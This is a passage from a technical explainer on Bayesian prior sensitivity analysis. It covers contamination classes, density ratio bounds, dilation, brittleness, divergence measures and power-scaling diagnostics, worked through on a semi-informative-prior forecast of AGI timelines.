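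The contamination class contains the 1/100 prior only if ε is at least 67%, because near p = 0 that prior has only a third of the original's density. It doesn't contain the 1/1000 prior for any ε below one, because every contaminated prior keeps some fraction of the original's density at high rates, where the 1/1000 prior has almost none. Other priors in the class can match the upper end of the parametric range once ε reaches about 43%, and the lower end once it reaches about 60%.

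A narrow range from ε = 0.1 is reassuring only to someone who is at least 90% confident in the 1/300 prior. The parametric family better represents Davidson's doubt, which was about the first-trial probability.

The effect of the same ε also depends on how well the original prior fits the record. Laplace's uniform prior gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and replacing a tenth of that prior with another distribution Q can move the chance to anywhere between 2.4% and 30%. The range is wide because 64 failures in a row had a probability of only 1/65 under the uniform prior, so a Q that makes them much more likely gains a lot of weight. For example, a Q that says AGI is impossible goes from 10% of the prior to 88% of the posterior, which lowers the chance to 2.4%.

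Al-Labadi and Evans connect this kind of sensitivity with prior-data conflict, which occurs when the true value lies in the tails of the prior. They find that inferences based on how much the data raise or lower the probability of each value are robust when there is no such conflict, but may not be when there is. This is another argument against using Laplace's rule for AGI, besides the high probability of AGI it implies for 1956.

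### Small changes

Local sensitivity is the rate at which the answer changes when the analyst starts to alter the prior. For contamination, it is the derivative of F at ε = 0. Write F₀ for the original forecast and Z for the average of L under the original prior, 0.824. The quotient rule then gives

dF/dε = E[(h − F₀)L] / Z

The derivative is again an average over Q, so it reaches its extremes when Q puts all its weight on a single yearly chance p. Its lowest value is −0.042/0.824, or −0.051, at p = 0, and its highest is 0.080, at p just under 1.7%. Each percentage point of contamination can therefore lower the forecast by about 0.05 percentage points or raise it by about 0.08.

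For ε = 0.1, these slopes give a range of 3.7% to 5.0%, close to the exact range of 3.7% to 5.1%. For ε = 0.5, they give 1.7% to 8.2%, while the exact range is 1.9% to 10%. The straight-line approximation works well when doubt is small but understates the upper end when doubt is large. Local measures are useful when a model has many inputs, because one derivative for each input shows where to use the more demanding global analysis.

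### Bounds on the odds

The simplest density ratio class uses the original density as the floor and k times that density as the ceiling. Each prior in the class is the original density multiplied at every p by a weight between 1 and k, then rescaled. Switching from the original prior to another in the class can change the odds of an event (its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen) by at most a factor of k. The odds are multiplied by k when the weight is k at every p where the event holds and 1 everywhere else, and divided by k when those weights are swapped.

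The same limit holds after an update because Bayes' theorem multiplies the floor, the ceiling and every curve between them by the same likelihood, which leaves the ceiling at k times the floor. The posteriors therefore also form a density ratio class, a property called closure under updating. The class is also closed when the analyst drops some parameters and looks at the distribution of the rest. According to Wang and colleagues, Larry Wasserman proved in 1992 that no other kind of class has both properties.

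In the 2021 case, the original odds of AGI by 2036 are 16 to 363. With k = 2, the limit on the odds keeps the forecast between 2.2% and 8.1%. The exact range, 3.3% to 5.4%, is narrower because the weights can depend on p but not on whether AGI arrives. A prior can put more weight on high rates, but even at a high rate AGI may not come by 2036. A range like the one from Davidson's first-trial probabilities requires a k of about 10.

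If the floor and the ceiling have different shapes, the gap between them can change with the data. It widens when the observations are more probable with the ceiling as the prior than with the floor as the prior. This can happen when the ceiling has heavier tails and the observations are extreme.

Wang and colleagues use closure to analyse models that can generate artificial data but whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. They rescale the floor and the ceiling into two ordinary priors, draw parameters from each, and simulate data from those parameters. Neural networks trained on the simulations then estimate the posterior for each prior. To find the gap between the posterior bounds, they compare prior and posterior densities at the same parameter value, where the unknown likelihood cancels out. Analysing the whole class takes roughly as much computation as two conventional analyses.

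Simulations of AI progress such as Kwa's are models of this general type, so the method could in principle give a range of answers for them. Someone would first have to add a step that updates the simulation on observed data.

### When evidence widens the range

In the 2021 case, the record of failures makes the range much narrower. Without the record, the chance of AGI within sixteen years ranges from 4.6% to 14.6% across the class with ε = 0.1, because Q can put all its probability on immediate success. With the record, the range is 3.7% to 5.1%, because the 64 failures rule out the most extreme alternatives.

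Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities. This is called dilation when it happens whatever the evidence turns out to be. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) uses a two-coin example like this one. One coin is fair and the other has a completely unknown bias. Before the tosses, the probability that the coins will land the same way up is exactly 1/2, whatever the bias. If the fair coin then lands heads, they match only if the other also lands heads, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is just as wide if the fair coin lands tails.

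Something similar could happen with an AI benchmark. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2036 a 10% chance and is waiting for a benchmark score that will be either high or low. On one view, a high score has a 60% chance if AGI is coming by then and a 30% chance if it isn't. On a rival view these figures are reversed, because developers who are making little real progress have more reason to train for the benchmark. If the forecaster's set of priors includes every possible weighting of the two views, the 10% becomes a range of 5% to 18% after a high score and 6% to 16% after a low one.

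*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) shows that dilation can arise in ordinary medicine. Guidelines tell doctors to update a patient's probability of illness using the test's error rates, and to repeat the calculation for every plausible pair of rates when these are uncertain. Obradović and Ziegler prove that a test causes dilation exactly when the plausible rates include one pair at which the result is unrelated to the illness and another at which it is related. This can happen because researchers usually judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes, which leaves the true error rates uncertain. An influential early study of chest scans for COVID-19 reported that they detected 96.5% of the cases found by a standard laboratory test, and Obradović and Ziegler find its data consistent with dilation.

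Whether dilation is a fault depends on what the range represents. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes dilation as troubling if the range is an estimate of some true probability, since people usually collect data to narrow an estimate. It is much less of a problem if the two ends are the prices at which someone would buy or sell a bet, because a wider range only means they decline more bets. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies other updating rules, under which the range can shrink whatever the evidence is, and gives dilation as one motive for them.

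In the benchmark example, the wider range seems right. The forecaster never knew what a high score would mean, and the original 10% did not depend on knowing that.

### Brittleness and stability

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that two analysts can observe the same data and reach opposite conclusions even if their models are as close as one likes by a standard measure of distance. Collecting more data does not prevent this.

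Their simplest example concerns the average of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The first analyst's model has a parameter that shifts probability from one end of the interval to the other, and a uniform prior over that parameter. The second analyst copies the model but makes the probability in a very narrow band around 1/2 a billion times smaller unless the parameter exceeds 0.999. Both analysts initially expect an average of about 1/2. Then they observe a single data point at 1/2, measured precisely enough to fall inside the band. The first analyst still expects about 1/2. Under the second analyst's model, the observation is almost impossible unless the parameter exceeds 0.999, so the second analyst's estimate jumps to nearly 1.

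Another theorem applies to classes of priors defined by finitely many features, such as the average and spread of the data. Under weak conditions, the posterior answers from such a class again include every possible value. The fixed-median class has a milder form of this weakness, since its lowest forecast is zero.

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a model with a gap exactly where the data later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would count against the whole method. They also argue that any method able to learn from data will have this instability. In another example, they limit how much the probability of the data can vary among the distributions that the prior allows. If all of them make the data equally probable, nobody learns anything from the data, and the highest answer in the class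 is 50% both before and after the update. If the probability can range from half to twice a reference value, the highest answer after the update is 80%. If it can range from a tenth to ten times that value, the highest answer is 99%.

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves results that point the other way. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If Z is the average likelihood of the data under the original prior, with the likelihood scaled so that it never exceeds one, then

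distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors

Sprungk explains why this does not contradict the brittleness theorems. Owhadi and colleagues call two models close if, for each parameter value, they give similar probabilities to every set of possible data. Two close models can still have likelihoods that differ hugely in relative terms at the observed data, if the region around that data is small enough. Sprungk compares likelihoods at the observed data, averaged over the prior, which excludes such differences. Also, a class of priors defined by a few features is usually much larger than a small neighbourhood of one prior.

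For the 2021 forecast, Z is 0.824 and the multiplier is 2.4, so replacing a tenth of the prior (ε = 0.1) can change the forecast by at most 24 percentage points. This bound is very loose, since the largest actual change is under one point. For Laplace's prior the multiplier is 130, so the bound at ε = 0.1 exceeds 100 percentage points and is uninformative.

Using a count of failures as the data also limits brittleness. Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and each of Davidson's trials can only succeed or fail. The record of 64 failures had a probability of 82% under the original prior, so a tiny change to the model cannot make that record nearly impossible. If the change alters no event's probability by more than one percentage point, the forecast stays between 3.0% and 5.4%. A long series of finely measured benchmark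 scores would limit brittleness less, because any exact series has a very small probability.

Sprungk agrees with Owhadi and colleagues that sensitivity grows with the amount of data, because Z shrinks. Suppose an AI agent finishes 800 of 1,000 jobs and the prior over its success rate is uniform. Z is then about 0.03 and the multiplier is 63. Moving 1% of the prior probability to a success rate of exactly 80% gives that value 24% of the posterior probability. The forecast for the next job hardly changes, because almost all of the posterior was already close to 80%.

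## Measuring the distance between two posteriors

A range such as 1.5% to 8.9% for AGI by 2036 describes a single forecast. Someone who plans to use one model for many questions may also want a number that measures how far a change of prior moves the whole posterior. Statisticians call such a number a divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The total variation distance in Sprungk's bound is an example.

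Two forecasters who use Davidson's model with first-trial probabilities of 1/300 and 1/1000 have priors of Beta(1, 299) and Beta(1, 999) over p, the yearly chance of AGI. After 64 years without AGI, their posteriors are Beta(1, 363) and Beta(1, 1063), which give a 4.2% and a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036. Whether these posteriors count as close depends on the measure of distance.

### Five measures

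*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten measures of the distance between distributions and shows that two distributions can converge at very different rates depending on the measure. Work on priors most often uses five of them, including total variation distance. In the formulas below, P and Q are distributions with densities f and g.

*Hellinger distance* uses the overlap ∫√(fg), which is 1 when the densities coincide and 0 when no value is possible under both.

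*Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average of ln(f/g) over P. It is large when P puts probability on values that Q nearly rules out, and infinite when Q rules them out entirely. Swapping P and Q changes the result, because the average is then over Q.

*Rényi divergence* is a family of measures indexed by an order, *a*. It approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as *a* approaches 1, and at *a* = 1/2 it is a function of the Hellinger distance. Higher orders give more weight to values where f/g is large. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence never decreases as the order increases.

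*Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. For a single parameter, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Symmetric? | Effect of a change of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all events A | 0 to 1 | Yes | None |
| Hellinger | √(1 − ∫√(fg)) | 0 to 1 | Yes | None |
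| Kullback–Leibler | ∫ f ln(f/g) | 0 to ∞ | No | None |
| Rényi, order a | ln(∫ fᵃg¹⁻ᵃ) / (a − 1) | 0 to ∞ | Only at a = 1/2 | None |
| Wasserstein | Area between the cumulative curves | 0 to the width of the parameter's range | Yes | Changes in proportion |

Only the Wasserstein distance depends on units. It becomes a hundred times larger if the forecasters write the yearly chance as a percentage instead of a fraction. The other measures would not change even if the forecasters switched to the logarithm of the yearly chance, because at each point the switch would multiply f and g by the same factor.

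Published values are not always comparable because papers scale the distances differently. Hellinger distance has a maximum of √2 in Gibbs and Su, and total variation has a maximum of 2 in van Erven and Harremoës.

### The running example in closed form

Beta(1, b) has density b(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The overlap between Beta(1, b) and Beta(1, c) is therefore √(bc) times the integral of (1 − p) raised to the power (b + c)/2 − 1. That integral is 2/(b + c), so the squared Hellinger distance is

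**H² = 1 − 2√(bc)/(b + c)**

For the two priors, with b = 299 and c = 999, H² is 0.158 and H is 0.40. For the two posteriors, with b = 363 and c = 1063, H² is 0.129 and H is 0.36. The formula depends only on the ratio of c to b, and the record of failures, which adds 64 to both numbers, lowers that ratio only from 3.3 to 2.9.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ln(f/g) is ln(b/c) + (b − c) ln(1 − p). The average of ln(1 − p) under Beta(1, b) is −1/b, which gives

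**KL = c/b − 1 − ln(c/b)**

The distance between the posteriors is 0.85 when averaged over the 1/300 posterior and 0.42 when averaged over the 1/1000 posterior. The first figure is larger because the 1/300 posterior gives a 2.6% probability to yearly chances above 1%, while the 1/1000 posterior gives them only 0.002%. The difference between directions is larger under Rényi divergence of order 2, which is 0.57 when P is the 1/1000 posterior but infinite when P is the 1/300 posterior, because the 1/1000 posterior's tail is too thin.

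The total variation distance is 0.38. The two posteriors differ most on whether the yearly chance exceeds about 0.15%, which has a probability of 57% under one and 20% under the other. The Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two average yearly chances, 1/364 − 1/1064, or 0.0018.

The table adds a comparison with the forecaster who starts at 1/100.

| Measure | 1/300 and 1/1000, priors | 1/300 and 1/1000, posteriors | 1/300 and 1/100, posteriors |
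|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Hellinger | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Kullback–Leibler, averaged over the 1/300 distribution | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Kullback–Leibler, averaged over the other distribution | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Wasserstein | 0.0023 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| Gap in the forecast for the next 16 years | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.7 points |

Moving the prior from 1/300 to 1/1000 is a bigger change than moving it to 1/100 when measured by total variation and Hellinger distance, but it changes the forecast less. In this example the Hellinger distance depends on the ratio between the typical yearly chances, while a forecast over sixteen years depends mostly on the difference between them. An analyst who used Hellinger distance to judge which of the two alternative priors matters more to the forecast would therefore pick the wrong one.

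### What a value of 0.36 means

Raw values of a divergence are hard to interpret. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026) acknowledge this problem for all such measures in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*. A common remedy is calibration, which means finding a simple pair of distributions that are as far apart as the two posteriors.

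Roos, Martins and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian hierarchical models*, use two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. A Hellinger distance of h equals the distance between two such curves when their means differ by

√(−8 ln(1 − h²))

The two posteriors are as far apart as two normal curves whose means differ by 1.05 standard deviations. The priors were 1.17 apart on the same measure, so 64 years of evidence have narrowed the gap by about a tenth.

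*Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) uses coins to calibrate Kullback–Leibler divergence, a method taken from a 1989 paper by McCulloch. A divergence of d corresponds to the gap between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability ½ + ½√(1 − e⁻²ᵈ). A value of 0.85 then corresponds to a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, and 0.42 to one that lands heads 88% of the time. The coins make the same two posteriors seem much further apart than the normal curves do.

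Roos and colleagues also make a small change to the prior and divide the distance between the posteriors by the distance between the priors. A ratio near zero means the data nearly erase the change, and a ratio of one means they don't reduce it. When the change is to the first-trial probability 1/N, the ratio after n failures is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). The ratio is 0.82 at 1/300 and 0.94 at 1/1000, but only 0.015 for Laplace's rule.

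The ratio can exceed one. In an example from Roos and colleagues, it was 0.355 for a part of the model that captured structured variation and 1.568 for a part that captured independent noise. Larger changes to a prior can also be magnified in the posterior. For example, changing a tenth of Laplace's prior moved 88% of the posterior.

Wasserstein distances need a unit that readers can interpret. *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (Mikhaeil and Green, 2025) measures the distance from a prior to its own posterior, using a version of the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. It suggests dividing this distance by the prior's standard deviation, so that a study that removed all uncertainty without moving the average would score 1. By this measure, the 64 years without AGI moved Laplace's forecaster by 1.9, the 1/300 forecaster by 0.25 and the 1/1000 forecaster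 by 0.09.

The distance can also be measured in observations. *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2021) measures a prior's impact by how many extra observations someone with a baseline prior would need to bring their posterior closest to the actual one. With Laplace's uniform prior as the baseline, a simple count works for the running example, since 298 further failures would turn the uniform prior into the 1/300 prior and 998 would turn it into the 1/1000 prior. The paper averages over the observations that might plausibly come next, because a prior that conflicts with the data can have a much larger effect than its simple count suggests.

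### From the posterior to the forecast

Forecasters usually want to predict an event or a date, and they estimate p in order to do so. If the same rule turns p into a prediction under both posteriors, the divergence between the predictions cannot exceed the divergence between the posteriors. This is the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for Rényi divergences of every order.

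A small divergence therefore limits the disagreement on every forecast. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so if the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.0002, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most one percentage point. For the two AGI posteriors the limit is 46 points, which is too loose to be useful because the actual gap for 2036 is 2.7 points. When the distances are computed directly on whether AGI arrives by 2036, the Hellinger distance falls from 0.36 to 0.06 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.85 to 0.017.

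A large divergence between two posteriors may hardly change the forecast of interest. In the earlier example of an AI agent that finishes 800 of 1,000 jobs, the change to the prior moves the posterior by a total variation distance of 0.24 but changes the forecast for the next job by only about 0.014 percentage points.

The Wasserstein distance of 0.0018 can mislead in the other direction, because it is in units of yearly probability and so looks negligible next to a 2.7-point gap between the forecasts. Any increase in the yearly probability p raises the probability of at least one success in sixteen years by at most sixteen times as much, so the forecasts can differ by at most 16 × 0.0018, or 2.9 percentage points. In this case, that upper bound is close to the actual gap.

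Each posterior implies a distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, and the total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.26. The forecasters disagree most about whether AGI will arrive within about 620 years, which one considers 63% likely and the other 37%. Most people who ask about AI timelines are interested in much shorter periods.

The Wasserstein distance between the dates is infinite. Under both posteriors, the probability of still waiting after m years falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, and so is the area between the two curves of this probability. If all dates after 2100 count as 2100, the distance becomes 4.8 years, which is easy to interpret but depends on the cut-off.

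*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) shows that two posteriors can have a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence and still have arbitrarily different means and variances. For example, moving 0.1% of a forecast's probability a million years into the future gives a divergence of only 0.001 but delays the average date by a thousand years. A small divergence only guarantees that events have similar probabilities under both posteriors, so a forecaster who reports a mean date should check the mean separately. Medians are usually a safer summary for this reason.

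Two distributions can also be close in Wasserstein distance without being close in total variation. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a density that ripples around the uniform density. As the ripples get narrower, the Wasserstein distance between the two densities goes to zero because the probability has a shorter distance to move, but the total variation distance stays at 0.32.

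### Distances from a single fitted posterior

For most models, software produces a few thousand draws from the posterior, and repeating this for every alternative prior can take a long time. *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit* (Sugasawa, 2024) shows how to calculate the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the draws of one fitted posterior.

Let w be the alternative prior density divided by the original one at each parameter value. Both posteriors use the same likelihood, so multiplying the original posterior f by w and rescaling gives the alternative posterior:

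g = f × w / E(w)

Here E is an average over the original posterior. Substituting this into the overlap gives ∫√(fg) = E(√w)/√E(w), and ln(f/g) becomes ln E(w) − ln w. The two distances are therefore

**H² = 1 − E(√w)/√E(w)**

**KL = ln E(w) − E(ln w)**

The likelihood no longer appears in the formulas, and every average uses draws the analyst already has. In the running example with 1/300 as the original prior, w is proportional to (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰, and the constant of proportionality cancels, so it can be set to 1. The averages of w, √w and ln w are then 363/1063, 363/713 and −700/363, which give H² = 0.129 and KL = 0.85, as before.

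The calculation becomes unstable when the alternative prior is wider than the original. If the analyst fits the model with the 1/1000 prior and asks about the 1/300 prior, w is proportional to (1 − p)⁻⁷⁰⁰. It is therefore largest at high values of the yearly chance p, which the 1/1000 posterior almost never produces. w has a finite average but infinite variance, and the 1% of draws with the largest w contribute about a fifth of the average. A sample of a few thousand draws can easily miss much of that contribution. Sugasawa recommends fitting the model with the wider prior and treating the narrower one as the alternative.

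Sugasawa presents the method as an improvement on importance sampling, which reweights the draws to imitate the alternative posterior. Both methods use the same weights w, however, so a wide alternative prior causes problems for both. His identities avoid estimating the posterior density, though, which is difficult with many parameters.

Sensitivity to the prior also depends on which posterior is measured. In one of his examples, he fitted a flexible curve to 50 simulated data points and varied the priors on two parameters that control the curve's size and smoothness. The joint posterior of the parameters and the curve was more sensitive to these changes than the posterior of the curve alone, so someone who only wanted predictions from the curve could have worried needlessly about the parameters. He also extends the identities to hierarchical models, using data on rat tumours as an example.

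Kallioinen and colleagues' priorsense package uses a different measure, the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance. Odnoblyudova and colleagues propose the Fisher divergence, which takes the squared difference between the slopes of the two log densities and averages it over the original posterior. It also needs only one set of draws, and for a beta prior its largest value over a rectangular range of the prior's parameters always occurs at a corner, so that value is quick to find. Its weakness is that its value depends on how the analyst writes the parameter being estimated. For the 1/300 and 1/1000 posteriors, it is about 490,000 if that parameter is the yearly chance and 7.5 if it is the logarithm of that chance.

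### Curvature as a local measure

The distances so far compare two complete priors. Al-Labadi and colleagues look at epsilon-contamination by another prior, Q, when ε is small. The Rényi divergence between the old and new posteriors starts at zero, where its slope is also zero because it cannot go below zero. Its curvature is therefore the first sign of sensitivity. They prove that it equals

a × Var(q/π₀)

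where q and π₀ are the densities of Q and the original prior, and the variance is over the original posterior. For small ε, the divergence is about ε²/2 times the curvature. (One approximation in their paper has a minus sign here, which must be a slip, since it would make the divergence negative.)

In their example with 20 simulated coin tosses, 11 of them heads, mixing Beta(3, 3) into a uniform prior gives a curvature of 0.05 at order 1. Mixing a narrower prior with the same average into Beta(1, 3), which has an average heads probability of 0.25, gives a curvature of 0.21.

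For AGI, mixing the 1/1000 prior into the 1/300 prior gives a curvature of 1.0 at order 1, so ε = 0.1 moves the posterior by a divergence of about 0.005. Mixing in the 1/100 prior instead gives an infinite curvature, although replacing a tenth of the prior in this way only raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.6%. The curvature is infinite because of yearly chances so high that a simulation would never draw them. An estimate from simulated draws would be finite, but it would keep growing as the analyst added more draws.

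Al-Labadi and colleagues also cover blending two priors by multiplying powers of their densities. The curvature is then a × Var(ln(q/π₀)), which is 3.7 for the 1/1000 prior and 0.30 for the 1/100 prior. The logarithm removes the infinity, but this measure again ranks the two alternative priors in the opposite order to the forecast.

### How quickly the distance shrinks

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that priors eventually stop mattering, but it does not give the size of their effect after n observations. Ley, Reinert and Swan (2015), in *Distances between nested densities and a measure of the impact*, derive upper and lower bounds on the Wasserstein distance between the posterior under a given prior and the posterior under a flat one. For a success rate with a beta prior, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n.

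Suppose an AI agent finishes 30 of 40 jobs, and one analyst uses a uniform prior while another uses the Jeffreys prior. The distance between their posteriors then lies within limits of 0.6 and 3.0 percentage points. After 300 successes in 400 jobs, the limits fall to 0.06 and 0.3 points, so with this much relevant data the choice between the two priors hardly matters.

*A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (Ghaderinezhad and Ley, 2018) extends the limits to any two priors, provided that the range of values possible under one posterior contains the range possible under the other. The gap between the posterior means is always a lower limit on the distance, and equals the distance if the ratio of the two prior densities only rises or only falls with the parameter.

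The limits can be hard to calculate for complicated posteriors or for several parameters at once, so *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)* (2020) introduces a more practical version.

The ratio between Davidson's priors always falls as p rises, or always rises, depending on which prior comes first. After n failures, the Wasserstein distance between the posteriors of forecasters who began at 1/N and 1/M, with M the larger number, is therefore exactly

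1/(N + n) − 1/(M + n) = (M − N) / ((N + n)(M + n))

Once n is much larger than N and M, the distance falls in proportion to 1/n². But n is now 64, which is small next to 300 and 1000, and the distance has fallen only from 0.0023 to 0.0018. Reducing it to a tenth of its original size would take about 1,100 years without AGI.

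## Strengthening and weakening the prior

Measuring how far a change of prior moves a posterior requires a second prior. Power-scaling generates one automatically by raising the original prior to a power, which makes it stronger or weaker. Raising the likelihood to a power in the same way shows how much the posterior depends on the data. Kallioinen and colleagues based the diagnostic in their priorsense package on this idea.

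### Raising a distribution to a power

Power-scaling raises a prior density π(θ) to a power α and rescales the result so that it integrates to one. An α above 1 makes the density's peaks higher and its tails thinner, and an α below 1 flattens it. For a normal prior, power-scaling keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by √α, so α = 2 reduces a standard deviation of 2.5 to about 1.8.

Raising the likelihood to the power α = 2 has the same effect as seeing every independent observation twice, and α = 1/2 the same effect as seeing half as many observations.

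In the AGI example, the prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300 has a density proportional to (1 − p)²⁹⁸, so a power only multiplies the exponent. Doubling gives an exponent of 596, which is the prior with a first-trial probability of 1/598. Halving gives 149, or a first-trial probability of 1/151. The likelihood of 64 failures, (1 − p)⁶⁴, becomes that of 128 or 32 failures. The formula for AGI by the end of 2036 then gives these forecasts:

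| Part scaled | Power 1/2 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 16/230 = 7.0% | 16/379 = 4.2% | 16/677 = 2.4% |
| Likelihood | 16/347 = 4.6% | 16/379 = 4.2% | 16/443 = 3.6% |

The prior matters much more than the record of failures. Doubling or halving the prior's strength covers only part of Davidson's uncertainty about the first-trial probability. Moving that probability from 1/300 to 1/1000 requires raising the prior to the power of 3.35, and moving it from 1/300 to 1/100 requires a power of 0.33.

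### Reweighting the draws

For models without an exact solution, Kallioinen and colleagues avoid refitting with five steps:

1. Fit the model once and keep the draws from its posterior, along with the prior density and likelihood at each draw.
2. Choose a power α near 1 for either the prior or the likelihood.
3. Give each draw a weight equal to the density of the scaled part raised to the power α − 1.
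4. Smooth the largest weights.
5. Compare the weighted draws with the original ones.

The third step is importance sampling, in which each weight is the ratio of the target density to the density that produced the draw. Here the target is π(θ)^α × L(θ) and the draws come from π(θ) × L(θ), where L is the likelihood. The likelihood cancels and leaves

**w = π(θ)^(α − 1)**

For the AGI prior with α = 2, w is proportional to (1 − p)²⁹⁸. The average of (1 − p)²⁹⁸ under the original posterior is 363/661, and the average of (1 − p)²⁹⁸ times the chance of AGI within sixteen years is 363/661 − 363/677. Dividing the second average by the first gives 2.4%, which matches the result from refitting.

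Importance sampling fails when a few draws have enormous weights. To deal with this, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights, then replace those weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. With 4,000 draws, the default in the statistics program Stan, this changes the 189 largest weights. In their simulations with exponential distributions, smoothing always gave smaller errors than the raw weights.

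The fitted curve also shows when the method has failed. Its shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. The raw weights have infinite variance if k is above 0.5 and an infinite mean if k is 1 or more. Vehtari and colleagues found that smoothed estimates remain reliable for k up to about 0.7, so the software issues a warning above that value. With fewer than about 2,000 draws, the limit is lower: 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws.

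In the AGI example, k can be calculated exactly. Halving the power of the 1/300 prior gives weights proportional to (1 − p)⁻¹⁴⁹, so k is 149/363, or 0.41, which is safe. Using draws from the 1/1000 posterior to approximate the 1/300 posterior gives a k of 700/1063, or 0.66, just inside the limit. Using them to approximate the 1/100 posterior gives 0.85, which should trigger the warning. In such cases, Kallioinen and colleagues use a second method that shifts and rescales the draws to match the target better.

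Sugasawa's identities also need only one fit, but they measure sensitivity only to the prior. Power-scaling measures sensitivity to both the prior and the likelihood, and comparing the two sensitivities helps explain why a posterior is sensitive.

### From a distance to a warning

The package compares the original and weighted draws with the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two densities with their average. Nguyen and Vreeken's *Non-parametric Jensen-Shannon Divergence* replaces the densities with cumulative curves, which give the probability of a value at or below each point. These curves can be computed directly from the draws, whereas densities have to be estimated by smoothing.

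If P and Q are the two cumulative curves, the distance is

**√( ∫ [P log₂(2P/(P + Q)) + Q log₂(2Q/(P + Q))] dθ / ∫ (P + Q) dθ )**

Dividing by the lower integral keeps the result between 0 and 1. Reversing the sign of θ can change the distance, so the package calculates it for both θ and −θ and uses the larger value.

The sensitivity score is the rate at which this distance grows as α moves away from 1, per doubling of the power. The package estimates it by averaging the slopes at powers of 1.01 and 1/1.01. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a score of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, a score of 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations, or the standard deviation changing by roughly 30%, when the power is doubled or halved. They based the threshold on their experiments and describe it as a guide that users can adjust.

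For the AGI posterior, the larger distance comes from the curve (1 − p)³⁶³, the probability that the yearly chance of AGI exceeds p. Changing the exponent by a small amount d produces a distance of about d/(2√(ln 2) × 364), or d/606. At α = 1, scaling the prior changes the exponent at a rate of 298 × ln 2 = 207 per doubling of α, and scaling the likelihood changes it at a rate of 64 × ln 2 = 44. Dividing these rates by 606 gives scores of 0.34 for the prior and 0.07 for the likelihood.

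An analyst who cares about one forecast can measure how fast it changes with α instead of how far the whole posterior moves. At α = 1, the slope per doubling of α is ln 2 times the covariance, across the original draws, between the forecast quantity and the logarithm of the density being scaled. For the probability of AGI by 2036, the slope is −2.3 percentage points when the prior is scaled and −0.5 when the likelihood is scaled.

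### Conflict or weak data

In a well-behaved model, scaling the likelihood should change the posterior because more data should make it narrower. Scaling the prior should have little effect if the data are plentiful. Kallioinen and colleagues interpret the two scores together:

| Prior score | Likelihood score | Usual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
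| High | Low, or much lower than the prior score | The data are weak relative to the prior |

As an example of prior-data conflict, suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, while the data give an estimate of 5, in the prior's tail, with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is 4.3. Doubling the power of the prior lowers it to 3.8, and doubling the power of the likelihood raises it to 4.6. Such opposite shifts are the clearest sign of conflict. Al-Labadi and Evans recommend checking for conflict before reporting results.

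Kallioinen and colleagues found this kind of conflict in a model that predicts body fat from thirteen easier measurements, including age, weight and the circumferences of body parts. They gave every coefficient the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior looked reasonable, but the wrist coefficient had a prior score of 0.12 and a likelihood score of 0.09. No other coefficient had a prior score above 0.03.

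The prior held the wrist coefficient too close to zero because it did not account for how little wrist circumference varies. Wrist circumference had a variance of 0.83 across the people measured, compared with 102.65 for the abdomen, and a measurement that varies less needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect on the prediction. Rescaling the priors to the spread of each measurement moved the wrist coefficient's posterior mean from −1.45 to −1.86. The prior score fell to 0.00, while the likelihood score was 0.08.

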